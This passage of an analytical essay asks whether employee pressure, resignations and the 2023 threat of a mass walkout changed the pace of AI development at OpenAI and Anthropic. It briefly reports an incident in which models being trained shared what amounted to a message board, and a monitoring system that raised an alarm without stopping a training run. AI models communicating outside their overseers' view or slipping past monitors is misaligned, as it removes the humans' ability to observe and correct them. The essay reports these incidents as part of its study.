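A pause after a serious breach is weak evidence that staff pressure matters, as an invented example shows. Suppose staff press for a pause, and an observer thinks it equally likely that their pressure adds 20 percentage points to the chance of one or has no effect. After a serious breach, the chance of a pause is 60% if pressure doesn't matter and 80% if it does. A pause should then raise the observer's confidence that pressure matters only from 50% to 57% (0.8 / (0.8 + 0.6)). In a quiet month, the chances might be 5% and 25%, and a pause should raise the observer's confidence to 83% (0.25 / (0.25 + 0.05)).

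On this reasoning, the summer pauses are poor evidence of staff power. Anthropic's November delay could be better evidence, because it began about four months after the Hugging Face breach, but other problems came to light in between. In *The Pacing of the Frontier*, Mowshowitz described a later disclosure that OpenAI had trained models for months while the models shared what was in effect a message board. OpenAI noticed this only because of the Hugging Face hack. Each such disclosure gave executives a new reason to slow down and worried employees a better argument, so incidents and staff pressure are compatible explanations. An incident might even make staff pressure effective, because managers find it harder to dismiss a warning that has just come true.

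### Share sales and leaders' own views

OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing to list on the stock market during the summer, which could have made them either less or more willing to slow development. A company about to sell shares wants fast growth, but it also wants to avoid a disaster or a public revolt by its scientists. Fear of either could have given employees unusual influence for a few months.

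Karpf was suspicious of the timing of Amodei's September essay for a different reason. He noted that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei called for slowing it down, and that the company was advertising a potential market of $30 trillion. A general slowdown threatens a company in the lead less than one trying to catch up, so commercial interest might explain the call.

It explains the unilateral pauses less well. Anthropic was closer to listing than OpenAI and slower to pause, and it announced its delay to pretraining 11 days after its shares began trading. This timing fits the idea that the coming share sale made a delay less attractive, but it could easily be a coincidence, and Anthropic had already paused some other training before the sale.

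Leaders' own beliefs are a simpler explanation, especially at Anthropic, where Amodei had worried about the dangers of AI for years before any of his employees signed the letter. Those beliefs may explain why Anthropic was willing to pause. The incidents better explain the timing, since Amodei presumably held much the same beliefs in mid-August, when the company saw no need to slow down.

Pachocki, a scientist and executive at OpenAI, proposed industry-wide limits on AI development, and Altman called the proposal the most important thing OpenAI had published in a while, according to Mills. Pachocki appears to have persuaded Altman, but the two may instead have reached the same view after the same breach. Altman's own account, that the breach changed his mind, supports the second explanation, but a chief executive has good reason to credit events rather than admit that employees pressured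 him into changing position.

### Where staff seem to have had more effect

The best evidence that dissent changed decisions at OpenAI concerns lobbying. Researchers and other employees told Curi they had helped move the company from resisting regulation towards working with state lawmakers. OpenAI backed a transparency bill in Illinois and, at the last moment, a bill in California on independent audits. Its president, Greg Brockman, dropped a plan to give another $25 million to a pro-AI political group that some researchers had openly criticised.

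The employees were describing their own success, so some scepticism is reasonable. But people with different motives gave similar accounts. A source close to the Trump administration complained that researchers had "neutered" OpenAI as a leader on policy. An investor in the company said that AI chief executives must take safety seriously and embrace regulation if they want to keep their best researchers. The investor saw the fear of losing staff as a reason to be more cautious, whereas in the pessimistic view it is a reason not to slow down.

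OpenAI disputed this account. A spokesperson welcomed the internal debate but said the company ultimately bases its policy positions on what it sees in its own technology. Sources close to the companies gave Curi another explanation, that executives had come to see some regulation as inevitable and wanted to shape it. Either explanation could account for the two bills, but neither accounts for the cancelled donation as easily, because a company that wants to shape regulation has good reason to keep funding its political allies.

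Even if staff deserve all the credit, these were small concessions compared with a slowdown. Brockman saves money by not making a donation, and a law on audits binds OpenAI's competitors too. These concessions are closer to the limits OpenAI accepted in its Pentagon contract in March than to pausing training. There is one report of staff influence closer to the models themselves. The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other’s AI* described OpenAI as rethinking a range of safety strategies in response to fears from "employees and others". That is evidence of some staff influence on safety work, but it doesn't show how much of the response was to employees or whether any of it slowed development.

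### What would settle the question

Internal documents from before each decision would be the most helpful evidence of whether staff pressure influenced it. If OpenAI's records showed that executives had agreed on the August pause as soon as the Astra test results arrived, with no mention of unrest, staff pressure would be a poor explanation. It would be a good one if the proposal for the pause included a forecast of how many researchers might resign without it. Messages between executives would probably be more revealing than board minutes, which lawyers often edit and which tend to record decisions more fully than the reasons for them.

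Testimony under oath could fill some of the gaps in the evidence, particularly if lawyers questioned executives and researchers separately about the same meeting. The lawyers could ask who first proposed the pause, whether anyone threatened to leave, and which options the company had rejected. A researcher's claim to have changed an executive's mind would be far more convincing if the executive confirmed it when he had no reason to flatter his staff.

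Companies also hold data that could answer the question without a court case. Dated internal surveys would show whether concern among capability researchers rose before a pause or only after managers announced it. Exit interviews and records of rejected job offers would show whether the company was losing staff and candidates because of how fast it was developing AI. An outside researcher could then compare companies that faced similar incidents but had different levels of dissent. If those with more dissent paused sooner or for longer, the case for staff influence would be much stronger than the public record of 2026 can support.

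## Whether resignations slow a company or remove its critics

An employee who resigns stops working on the company's models and can criticise them more freely. But the company loses someone who might have argued against its next risky decision. In Hirschman's railway example, the customers who cared most left first, and the loss of these critics did the lasting damage. OpenAI has lost many of its most worried employees since 2020, and Anthropic has begun to lose some of its own.

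### The group that founded Anthropic

Dario Amodei, OpenAI's vice president of research, left at the end of 2020. He had led the work on GPT-2 and GPT-3, the language models that made the company's reputation. Some of the people who built GPT-3 left with him, and they founded Anthropic in 2021, mainly out of concern about safety at OpenAI.

The departures didn't visibly slow OpenAI, which released ChatGPT in November 2022 and GPT-4 four months later. The staff who left might have objected to the timing of those releases had they stayed. Outsiders can't know how hard they would have fought, or whether Sam Altman would have listened.

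### OpenAI's safety staff in 2024

In July 2023 OpenAI set up its Superalignment team and promised it a fifth of the computing power the company had secured by then. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and the chief scientist, led the team with Jan Leike. Both resigned in May 2024. Goldman and Kahn (2024) reported in *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety* that Leike complained the company's safety culture had suffered over the years. Leike joined Anthropic the same month. Sutskever made no such complaint in public and said he was confident that OpenAI would build safe AI. In June he founded a competitor, Safe Superintelligence.

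OpenAI broke up the team they had led. Within two weeks of Leike's statement, it announced that it had begun training its next frontier model.

Daniel Kokotajlo, who joined OpenAI in 2022 to forecast AI progress, had already left in April. He told the New York Post (2024) that he had "lost hope that they would act responsibly", particularly in pursuing artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most things people can. He then founded the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. His departure helped change OpenAI's exit agreements, but there is no sign that it affected how fast the company trained models.

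In August 2024 Kokotajlo estimated that about 30 people at OpenAI had once worked on AGI safety and that about 16 were left. He also told Fortune (2024) that there was a "chilling effect" on staff who wanted to publish research on the risks, and that the communications and lobbying teams had gained influence over what the company published. He couldn't speak for everyone who had left, and some probably left for ordinary reasons. He is also a critic of the company, which did not respond to Fortune. But his estimate is the nearest thing to a public count of safety staff before and after a wave of departures, and it suggests that OpenAI didn't quickly replace the people it lost.

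Some departures led to others. Miles Brundage, a senior policy researcher, left in October 2024, and OpenAI closed the team he had led. Rosie Campbell followed a few weeks later. In a farewell message that Futurism quoted, she said she was unsettled by "the loss of so many people who shaped our culture". Granovetter's threshold model would predict this, since each resignation brings the remaining critics closer to the point where they would leave too.

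Steven Adler announced in January 2025 that he had left OpenAI as well, warning that the race to build AGI was a very risky gamble. Fortune (2025) reported that the Chinese company DeepSeek had impressed the industry that week with a cheap and capable model, and that Altman said he would bring forward some of OpenAI's releases in response. DeepSeek's model evidently affected OpenAI's schedule more than Adler's resignation did.

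### February 2026

The next group of resignations came from both Anthropic and OpenAI. CNN (2026) reported that Mrinank Sharma, the former head of Anthropic's Safeguards Research team, had warned on leaving that "the world is in peril". He talked of studying poetry next. OpenAI researcher Zoë Hitzig quit after two years over the company's advertising plans for ChatGPT, which she thought could lead it to manipulate users. She explained her reasons in the New York Times.

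In the same week, news came out that OpenAI had fired a senior safety executive who opposed its plan to allow erotica on ChatGPT, according to KFGO. The company said she had discriminated against a male colleague, an accusation she called "absolutely false". If her account is right, the company removed a critic who had chosen to stay.

Two weeks after Sharma's warning, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause. A company takes longer than that to rewrite a major policy, so the change is unlikely to have been a response to him. His resignation didn't prevent the change, and he could no longer object to it from inside the company.

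### Jacob Coxon

Coxon's resignation in September drew far more attention than any of these. Coxon, a pretraining researcher, had moved from OpenAI to Anthropic in May.

Coxon posted his announcement on the social network X on Tuesday, September 8, just after 5 p.m. in California. X builds the time of posting into each post's identification number, and his works out at 00:04 UTC on September 9. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) and The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) both gave the day as Tuesday, but Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*, put it on Monday, September 7. The copy that the Turkish site Harici embedded is dated September 9, as it was already Wednesday in Turkey.

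*A Blunt Warning from an AI Researcher Who Just Quit Anthropic* (Revkin, 2026) reproduced Coxon's full text that evening. Coxon wrote that many people at OpenAI had not taken in what was at stake. He thought Anthropic's staff had, but that they felt "locked in a race to get there first" because they trusted nobody else to act responsibly. He was optimistic that US companies could agree to slow down together, but thought that preventing a global race might take more, such as a temporary ban on making models more capable.

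In October, New York magazine interviewed Coxon and seven other former employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and the Chinese business site Huxiu summarised the interviews. Coxon decided to leave after discussing the coming year with Anthropic's head of research. Some of the people in those conversations no longer expected regulation to arrive in time, let alone international cooperation. He had also begun to fear the models he would be helping to train, and thought that if the next generation wasn't frightening, the one after it would be.

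### Why people noticed Coxon

Fortune (2026) counted at least four occasions since 2023 on which people more senior than Coxon had made much the same argument. But Coxon had spent three years making models more capable, while most of the well-known critics had worked on safety or policy, and readers could suppose that worrying was part of those critics' jobs.

Coxon had also left Anthropic, the company with the best reputation for caution, and given up money to do so. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that Anthropic's shares start to vest after six months, so he left two months too early to receive any. That made it hard to dismiss his warning as a way of promoting his employer's stock, though he did keep his shares in OpenAI.

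Then two senior colleagues who were staying backed him up. Hubinger replied about 80 minutes after the post, and Samuel Marks, who leads the Cognitive Oversight team, replied about six hours after it, going by the same numbering. Marks stressed that he was speaking for himself. He wrote that more senior employees were more concerned, and that researchers had no reliable way to align AI systems, only methods that nudge them towards better behaviour. Newport, in *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, found these replies more shocking than the resignation.

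Even Hubinger's estimate of the danger, more than 10% within a decade, was close to an older one. Nolan pointed out that in a 2022 survey of machine learning researchers, the typical respondent put the chance of extinction or a similar disaster from losing control of AI at 10%. The September estimate was new in that it came from a manager at the company building the systems.

The timing also helped Coxon's post get attention. Newton (2026) noted in *The AI safety vibe shift* that OpenAI had spent a weekend publishing worried blog posts just before Coxon's, which reached 159 million views. Hours earlier, Aidan Clark, OpenAI's vice president of research, had written that he was asking himself for the first time "if things are moving too fast" (Slashdot, *AI Insiders Issue New Warnings*, 2026).

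Critics thought the post lacked substance. Ian Krietzberg, who covers AI for Puck News, told Fortune (2026) that Coxon was not blowing the whistle, because he revealed no private information and accused neither company of specific wrongdoing. Coxon likewise told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise on safety to keep up with its competitors. He said he was concerned about what a company under pressure to race would do later.

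### What followed Coxon's post

The four biggest companies endorsed slower development on September 12, four days after he resigned, but much of the movement in that direction had begun without him. OpenAI and Anthropic had paused some evaluations during the summer, PBS reported, and both had disclosed pauses in training before he left. Members of Congress had already proposed suspending AI development until federal oversight was in place, according to The Straits Times.

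OpenAI's foundation added Paul Christiano, who used to lead alignment research at the company, to its board on September 9. He also joined the committee with the final say on safety. His appointment came a day after Coxon's post, but it was probably already under way, since board appointments take longer than a day to arrange.

OpenAI was also still speeding up in one respect. On the day Coxon resigned, the company told reporters that on August 28 it had started training a model significantly more powerful than Astra.

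Coxon's post changed the politics for a while. The investor David Sacks, who has advised President Trump on AI, demanded a halt to Anthropic's share sale pending an investigation of the "whistleblower" claims, The Daily Wire reported, though he had previously called the company's safety warnings a sales pitch. Anthropic listed in November anyway. Coxon may have made it easier for executives to issue the September 12 statements, since the public was suddenly paying attention. There is no evidence that he caused any company to delay training a model.

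### David Robinson

Robinson resigned from OpenAI on or just before October 3. He had led transparency work on its safety team, overseen the safety reports for 12 major launches, and written the current version of its Preparedness Framework, the policy that sets out which dangerous capabilities require which safeguards. In an essay for The Atlantic, he wrote that the company had "thrived by trial and error", and that this approach guarantees periodic failures that get bigger as the systems do. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) found no reported link between his departure and OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers that week.

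Robinson gave more detail than Coxon. 华尔街见闻's *OpenAI「12朝元老」辞职死谏*, a long Chinese paraphrase of his essay, includes his account of a training run in which the monitoring system raised an alarm but didn't stop the model. Staff ended the run by hand two and a half hours later. Robinson wanted AI companies to operate more like nuclear plants or busy airports, where one person's mistake can't cause a disaster. He said he had never met a colleague with practical experience of keeping such a system safe, and that he and his team were so busy with launches that they rarely had time to consider major changes.

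He concluded that the push for safety would have to come from outside. OpenAI replied that it was tightening security in research and testing and would keep its models from becoming more capable than it could safely manage. Constantin (2026) noted in *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* that the company had shelved the launch of a new Astra model that week because the model failed OpenAI's own safety tests. The decision seems to have come before the staffer's essay. It shows that people inside the company could still stop a launch, though the model already existed and its developers could keep improving it.

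After three and a half years, Robinson was among OpenAI's longest-serving employees, largely because the company had hired so rapidly. That also means few people were left who remembered the arguments of 2020 or had joined before ChatGPT made the company rich.

### Shaya Zarkesh

Zarkesh left Anthropic quietly around late August and explained why three months later. He had joined in October 2024 to do reinforcement learning research on models that operate computers, and later led a team building research infrastructure. He wrote in *A Letter to My Former Colleagues* (Zarkesh, 2026) that he was no longer confident the world was better off because Anthropic existed.

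He still thinks the company's founders were sincere, but he objects to where their reasoning leads. If Anthropic is more likely than its competitors to do good, staying ahead becomes a moral duty, and almost any safety measure that might make it lose the lead becomes hard to justify. He describes the company as first unsure whether to do capability research at all, then content to stay near the frontier without accelerating it, and finally eager to push towards recursive self-improvement.

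The letter is dated November 26, four days before Amodei announced the delay to pretraining. Zarkesh praises that delay in the letter, so he presumably added that praise when he revised it on December 1. He drew attention to the letter on X only on December 2 (杨, 2026, *Anthropic前研究员公开信爆火*), after Anthropic had made its decision. He may have argued for something similar while he worked there, but he doesn't say so.

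### The case for leaving

The simplest reason to resign is to stop helping, but one researcher's departure has a tiny direct effect. In the invented company of 1,000 capability researchers, losing one person slows research by about 0.03%, or less than three hours over a year. Losing someone who does the work of ten would slow it by about a day. The slowdown lasts only until the company hires a replacement.

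The effect on the whole field can be smaller still, because many people who leave keep building AI elsewhere. John Schulman left OpenAI for Anthropic in August 2024, then went to Thinking Machines, founded by OpenAI's former chief technology officer. Lilian Weng, who led safety work at OpenAI, also joined Thinking Machines. Coxon is unusual in having left the industry.

The publicity from a resignation probably matters more than the lost labour. Economists call a resignation a costly signal, meaning an act that people are unlikely to perform unless they believe what they say. Suppose an observer thinks there is a 20% chance that an employee truly fears a catastrophe, and that 10% of frightened employees would give up their shares and resign, but only 1% of the others would. After a resignation, the observer should put the chance that the fear is real at about 71% (0.02 / (0.02 + 0.008)).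 If 60% of frightened employees and 40% of the others would sign a letter, a signature should raise the chance from 20% to only 27%.

A resignation is stronger evidence of sincerity when the person gives up more. Coxon lost everything he would have earned in Anthropic shares. Kokotajlo risked his OpenAI shares by refusing to sign an exit agreement, although he ultimately kept them. Someone who resigns after selling several million dollars' worth of shares may be just as sincere but has given up less to show it.

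The sacrifice can prove only that a person is sincere. A frightened person can still be wrong, so Krietzberg's objection has some force against Coxon. It has less against Robinson, who described particular failures that other people could check.

Former employees can also talk to people they could hardly have approached before. Zarkesh had hundreds of conversations with staff at other companies, safety researchers and journalists, and was surprised by how much his view shifted. Former employees can do work that a current employee could not credibly do. Brundage founded AVERI, an organisation that promotes independent audits of AI companies, because he didn't think companies should audit themselves.

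Hubinger and Marks said most of what Coxon said and kept their jobs, so people at Anthropic didn't need to resign to say in public that AI could kill everyone. Employees might need to resign if they work at a less tolerant company or want to criticise specific decisions or colleagues.

Some people leave without expecting to change anything, so the likely effect on the company doesn't matter to their decision. Coxon told the magazine that his first step was not wanting to take part, his second was to quit, his third was probably to tell people, and he had no idea what the fourth would be.

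### The case for staying

Robinson's own career may be the best argument for staying. He had led the drafting of the policy whose rule on critical hacking abilities pointed OpenAI towards its pause in August 2026. The company already had such a rule before he rewrote the policy, and might well have paused without one after the summer's incidents. Still, the rule is more closely connected to that pause than any resignation is.

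A critic's replacement may also worry less about safety. Suppose a safety lead persuades managers to delay one launch in five, and the likely replacement would persuade them to delay one in ten. Over 12 launches, the safety lead would win about 2.4 delays and the replacement 1.2. Resigning does more good than staying only if the publicity, or a law it helps to pass, outweighs the loss of 1.2 delays, which it may or may not do. If the company leaves the job empty, the loss rises to about 2.4 delays.

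This argument applies much less to capability researchers. A pretraining researcher who stays mostly makes the next model better, so the company loses some speed and few objections if they leave. When a safety researcher leaves, the company also loses a critic. Most of the well-known people who left before Coxon worked on safety or policy, so companies have lost the least capability from the departures that removed the most internal criticism. The group that founded Anthropic is an exception, because its members had worked on both capabilities and safety.

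Critics of staying doubt that employees who stay have real influence. Kokotajlo tried to change OpenAI from within and found its leaders very good at hearing people out, agreeing with them and then doing nothing. Coxon described staying as partly a way to cope with feeling powerless, since a person who watches the next model being trained can feel a little safer. He also said Anthropic staff could politely tell each other on a video call that they were about to push the world towards destruction, and then go back to work.

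Staying can also change how an employee thinks. Zarkesh found it deeply uncomfortable to consider that work he was proud of might have done harm, and he didn't see how much this had biased him until he left. People who resign may face similar pressures, since someone who has given up a career over a danger has a reason to keep believing in it.

The events of September suggest that critics have the most effect when some resign and others stay. Separately, Coxon's resignation might have passed as one young researcher's opinion, and Hubinger's reply would have been one more alarming post from a safety researcher. Coxon drew attention to the claim by giving up his job, and his colleagues, who could see what he had seen, confirmed it. That only works while a company still has senior critics, and by late 2024 OpenAI had fewer of them than a year earlier.

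### When leaving creates a competitor

People who leave in protest may also speed up the race by starting a company of their own, and Anthropic is the main test of this risk. Karen Hao and Charlie Warzel reported in The Atlantic in November 2023 that OpenAI's leaders gave staff only weeks to launch ChatGPT after rumours that Anthropic was developing a chatbot. Anthropic did have one but was holding it back. If the report is right, Anthropic's caution didn't keep it from speeding up the race, because the prospect of competition was enough to hurry OpenAI.

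Zarkesh thinks Anthropic has since accelerated the race in three ways. It has advanced the frontier itself. Its models have helped Chinese companies through distillation, which means training a cheaper model on a better one's outputs. It has also pressured OpenAI and Google to concentrate on recursive self-improvement. In *Two Anthropics*, Dubach similarly argues that Anthropic, though founded to raise its rivals' standards, is the most aggressive developer at the frontier.

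Anthropic's defenders reply that the race would have happened anyway. OpenAI already had GPT-3 and Microsoft's money when the founders left, and Google had more researchers than either. They argue that if powerful AI is coming regardless, it's better to have a cautious company among the leaders. They can also point to practices that spread from Anthropic to its competitors. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, OpenAI published its first Preparedness Framework that December, and Google DeepMind followed with its own version in May 2024. Zarkesh himself credits Anthropic with valuable alignment research, useful precedents and real sacrifices, including the delay to pretraining.

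The dates fit the defenders' account, though governments were also asking companies for such policies in late 2023. It is less clear how much the policies slowed companies down. Anthropic has since withdrawn the strongest promise in its policy, and Robinson, who had written rules for OpenAI, left believing it was still moving too fast.

Much of the disagreement is about what Anthropic's rivals would do without it. Zarkesh argues that the company has an incentive to think badly of them, because the more it trusts OpenAI, the weaker its own excuse for racing. Jeff Wu, who spent six years at OpenAI and then worked at Anthropic, told New York magazine that in his experience OpenAI played down the most extreme risks, while Anthropic needed a story in which its competitors and China were irresponsible. Coxon also noticed what sometimes felt like "excessive paranoia" about both.

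Zarkesh gives the recent example of OpenAI publishing its models' perplexity losses, a measure of how well they predict text that companies usually guard closely. He considers this a real step towards a shared way of pacing development, but worries that Anthropic would find it hard to accept as one. He admits that OpenAI may favour the measure because it would benefit from it, and that the losses are only a rough guide to how dangerous a model is. So Anthropic could have good reasons to refuse, and even its own staff might struggle to tell those reasons from self-interest.

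Kokotajlo calls the general pattern "moral debt". A company gains power now by building the technology it fears, and promises to do good with that power later. It can easily keep putting off that promise while a competitor is still advancing. By this standard, Anthropic has begun to do a little of the good it owes. Lifland estimated that its six-week delay to pretraining would put off dangerous capabilities by two or three days, which would not make up for bringing ChatGPT forward by even a few months. Anthropic's influence on laws and other companies could matter far more than the delay, but nobody has found a good way to measure it.

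Anthropic's founders could have stayed at OpenAI and argued. They might have kept it more cautious, or Altman might have ignored them. Either way, they would not have created a rival to OpenAI worth around $1 trillion.

### Telling the effects apart

People tend to resign when a company is already becoming less cautious. A researcher who merely compared the company before and after would therefore blame the resignation for a decline that had caused it. The three explanations do predict different things:

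| Measure | Resignations slow the company | Resignations remove critics | Resignations are only a symptom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety staff and their computing power | Rise after the departure | Fall after the departure | Were already falling |
| Time spent on testing before a launch | Lengthens | Shortens sharply | Keeps to its earlier trend |
| Objections to launches | Managers accept more of them | Staff raise fewer of them | No sudden change |

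Suppose a company tested its last three models for 40, 36 and 32 days, and then its safety lead resigned. If the trend continued, it would test the next model for 28 days. If it tests for only 20, the trend doesn't account for the other eight days of the drop. If a rival that lost nobody also cuts its testing by eight days more than expected, competition is a likelier cause than the resignation.

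Quiet departures would help separate the effect of losing a critic from the effect of publicity. When a safety lead moves abroad for family reasons, the company loses the same objections as it would after a public resignation, but without the public warning. Comparing such cases with resignations like Robinson's would show what the warning adds. Jaravel, Petkova and Bell used the same idea when they studied inventors whose co-inventors had died early, because those deaths were unrelated to how well the teams were working.

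An outsider could do some of this with public documents. OpenAI publishes a safety report with each major model, and Robinson oversaw 12 of these reports. The outsider could check whether the reports after October 2026 cover fewer tests, appear later or describe fewer failures than the earlier ones. A researcher would need the company's internal records to learn who had objected to a launch and how often managers had overruled those objections.

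## The threat to leave together: OpenAI in November 2023

People who left OpenAI over safety mostly went one at a time or in small groups, and the company carried on without them. In November 2023, nearly all its staff threatened to leave at once. Within two days they had won the return of their dismissed chief executive, Sam Altman, which was most of what they wanted.

### From the dismissal to the return

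A nonprofit board controlled OpenAI, and its independent directors held no shares in the company. The board had six members: Altman, the company's president Greg Brockman, the chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, and three outsiders, Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner.

The board dismissed Altman at noon California time on Friday, November 17. OpenAI announced that he "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board". The board also removed Brockman as chairman, though it expected him to keep his job. He quit within hours, as did Jakub Pachocki, then head of research, and a few others. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, became interim chief executive. GeekWire, which reviewed more than 200 court documents, found that she had warned Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, only 10 to 15 minutes before Altman heard the news. Microsoft's technology chief, Kevin Scott,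 wrote that weekend that a "whole horde" of employees had told Altman and Brockman they would resign.

On Saturday, November 18, Microsoft's lawyers prepared a new subsidiary, Microsoft RAI Inc., for Altman and anyone who followed him. By that evening they had the papers ready to file on Monday morning.

**Sunday, November 19.** Talks about Altman's return failed, and the board replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the streaming site Twitch. That night Microsoft's chief executive announced that Altman and Brockman, "together with colleagues", would lead a new research team at Microsoft (Nadella, *A statement from Microsoft Chairman and CEO Satya Nadella*, 2023).

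On Monday, November 20, employees signed a letter telling the directors to reinstate both men and resign. Murati signed it, as did Sutskever, who had voted for the dismissal four days earlier.

**Tuesday, November 21.** Altman negotiated a new board while texting Microsoft's executives to ask which candidates they could accept. OpenAI announced his return late that night in California, when it was already Wednesday, the date Fortune gave, on the East Coast. Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of Salesforce, became chair, and Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, joined him. D'Angelo was the only one of the original six directors to keep a seat. Altman rejoined the board in March 2024.

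### How many people signed

A safe figure is more than 700 signatures, out of about 770 employees. The published counts differ mainly because people kept signing all day. Tech Monitor reported 505 of 700 employees, and Maginative's *OpenAI Employees Revolt, Demanding Board Resignation and Altman Reinstatement* reported more than 737 of 770. The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023) gave 747 of 770, or 97%, by the end of Monday, while other accounts gave 745. The Philadelphia Inquirer reported that the Associated Press had a copy of the letter but could not confirm that every signature came from an employee.

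InformationWeek's *500-plus OpenAI Workers Demand Board Resignations in Letter* quotes the signatories as writing that they "may choose to resign" and join Microsoft's subsidiary. This was a weaker commitment than the headlines implied, and nobody had to hand in notice by a given date.

### What the directors and staff knew

Much of the evidence about the dispute comes from Elon Musk's lawsuit accusing OpenAI and Altman of abandoning the company's nonprofit mission. In May 2026 the jury decided Musk had sued too late, so it never ruled on which side was right about the dismissal. The witnesses testified under oath, but most had reputations or money to protect, and Musk's lawyers had chosen the exhibits GeekWire read.

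Sutskever testified that he had considered removing Altman for at least a year and had spent about a year collecting evidence of a "consistent pattern of lying" (Reuters, *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof*, 2026). He wrote a 52-page memo at the board's request. In an earlier deposition, excerpted by Mowshowitz, he said he had waited because most directors were friendly to Altman until several left the board. Toner told the court there was "no single cause" but a pattern involving Altman's honesty and his resistance to oversight, CBS News reported. Murati testified that Altman would tell one person one thing and another the opposite (Khaleej Times, *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust*, 2026). Altman replied that there had been "misunderstandings" and that he was not trying to deceive the board (ABC7 News, *Musk v. Altman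 live updates*).

Most employees knew almost none of this when they signed. The board had published its one-line reason and wouldn't elaborate. According to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, Murati and other executives gave the directors 30 minutes to explain themselves or resign, or the executive team would quit. Murati had helped document the complaints against Altman, so she knew far more than the colleagues who signed with her.

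The directors misjudged the staff. Sutskever said in the deposition that he had not expected employees "to feel strongly either way" (CTech, *Ilya Sutskever breaks silence on OpenAI departure*). CTech reported from the trial that he also stayed off the internet that weekend and at first knew nothing of the revolt or Microsoft's plans. The law firm WilmerHale, which reviewed the affair for OpenAI's new board, found that the old board hadn't foreseen that the dismissal would destabilise the company.

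The 97% is therefore poor evidence of what staff would have thought of the memo. Mowshowitz believes the dismissal would have succeeded if the directors and Murati had explained it from the start. Nobody can check that, but their silence left Altman's supporters free to supply their own explanation.

### Why the threat was credible

Staff could move to Microsoft, which already ran OpenAI's models on its own computers. Nadella had pointed out on the Friday that Microsoft had a long-term agreement with access to everything it needed, so a team that moved there could have resumed much of the same work. Toner testified that Microsoft's offer to hire staff "significantly increased the credibility of employees' threats" to leave together, as Luciano-Adams (2026) reported in *Microsoft CEO Testifies in Oakland Trial, Defends Partnership with OpenAI*.

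Microsoft put the cost of hiring the staff at roughly $25 billion, enough to match their pay and unvested shares. That averages about $32 million for each of 770 people, though individual amounts must have varied enormously. At the trial, Nadella acknowledged a figure of up to $29 billion (Atkins, 2026, *Microsoft CEO Defends Role In OpenAI's Rehiring Of Altman*). The higher figure may have been a ceiling and the lower one an estimate. Neither was public when staff signed the letter, so they were relying on Microsoft's general assurances.

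The offer also changed what the directors could achieve by holding out. The signatories alleged that the board had told executives that letting OpenAI be destroyed would be consistent with its mission. That position makes some sense if destroying the company stops the work, but much less if the same people continue it at Microsoft, outside the nonprofit's control. Toner said the offer "changed the calculus for us" about how best to pursue the mission.

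The number of signatures mattered because the directors and every employee could see from it that a walkout would not be limited to Altman's friends. Directors who expected to lose 50 people could have planned to rebuild around the other 720. But 747 people signed the letter, and if only one in four had meant it, OpenAI would still have lost about 187 people, probably including most of its research leaders.

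The crisis also lasted only about four and a half days, too little time for people to calm down. The board had no replacement team ready, and at least two outside executives had reportedly refused the CEO job. Nadella testified that he didn't want recruiters to hire away OpenAI's employees, so the directors couldn't count on the staff staying through a month of talks.

Employees also had a financial reason to want Altman back. They and other insiders had been about to sell shares at a price that valued OpenAI at $86 billion, and the crisis put the sale in doubt, as Jones (2023) reported in *Satya Nadella added $63 billion in market value for Microsoft*. If a hypothetical employee hoped to sell $2 million of shares and thought the sale had a 90% chance if Altman returned and a 30% chance if he didn't, his return would have raised her expected proceeds by $1.2 million. The sale was back on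 after he returned.

The share sale gave staff a stronger reason to want Altman back than to leave. Microsoft's calculation covered unvested shares, but employees who moved could still have lost a lot of money on the shares they already owned. Altman later described joining Microsoft as the fallback if staff couldn't achieve their "primary goal" (Altman and Taylor). Nadella told lawyers it was "definitely not my preferred thing", but better than seeing everyone go to a competitor. The directors gave way before it became clear how many employees would have moved.

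### Pressure to sign

Some employees probably signed more out of fear than enthusiasm. Toner said in 2024 that many were afraid Altman would retaliate if they didn't support him. She was one of the directors who lost, so she has an obvious reason to believe that, but the counts also suggest that holding out became uncomfortable. When 505 people had signed, about 265 hadn't. By the end of Monday only 23 hadn't, few enough for colleagues to work out who they were. In Granovetter's model, that many signatures would have passed almost everybody's threshold.

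Employees could also have signed for reasons other than support for Altman. Sutskever, who had just written 52 pages against Altman, said he signed to try to keep the company from being destroyed. Other employees may have signed to protect their jobs or their shares.

Pressure probably doesn't explain the whole revolt. Scott's "horde" had come forward before the letter existed, and Pachocki and several others resigned on the first day. A core of loyal staff seems to have started the revolt, and others joined for a mixture of reasons, but the list of names doesn't show who had which reasons.

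### Was it a revolt against a slowdown?

OpenAI's summary of the WilmerHale review attributes Altman's dismissal to a loss of trust, and rules out concerns about product safety or "the pace of development". This is evidence against the common view of the episode as a fight between cautious directors and staff who wanted to go faster. The new board commissioned the review and published only a summary, so it deserves some suspicion. But Mowshowitz, who thinks Altman has a serious lying problem and had no reason to protect him, reached much the same conclusion.

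Safety played some part in the dispute. Toner has said that Altman gave the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes, which made his candour matter more. But the directors had not ordered anyone to stop training a model. Murati, their first choice to replace him, already ran research and products, so employees who signed the letter were not voting for faster development.

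The outcome may still have made a later slowdown less likely. Fortune concluded the next day that "the money won" and that Nadella would meet less resistance to his "need for speed". Two of the three directors who left, Toner and Sutskever, had worked on AI governance or safety. Nadella testified that he had proposed mostly business leaders as directors because he "didn't think the challenge was safety". He objected to two candidates with ties to Microsoft's competitors: Diane Greene, who had run Google's cloud business during the Maven protests, and the investor Bing Gordon (GeekWire). He also said the board could have ignored him.

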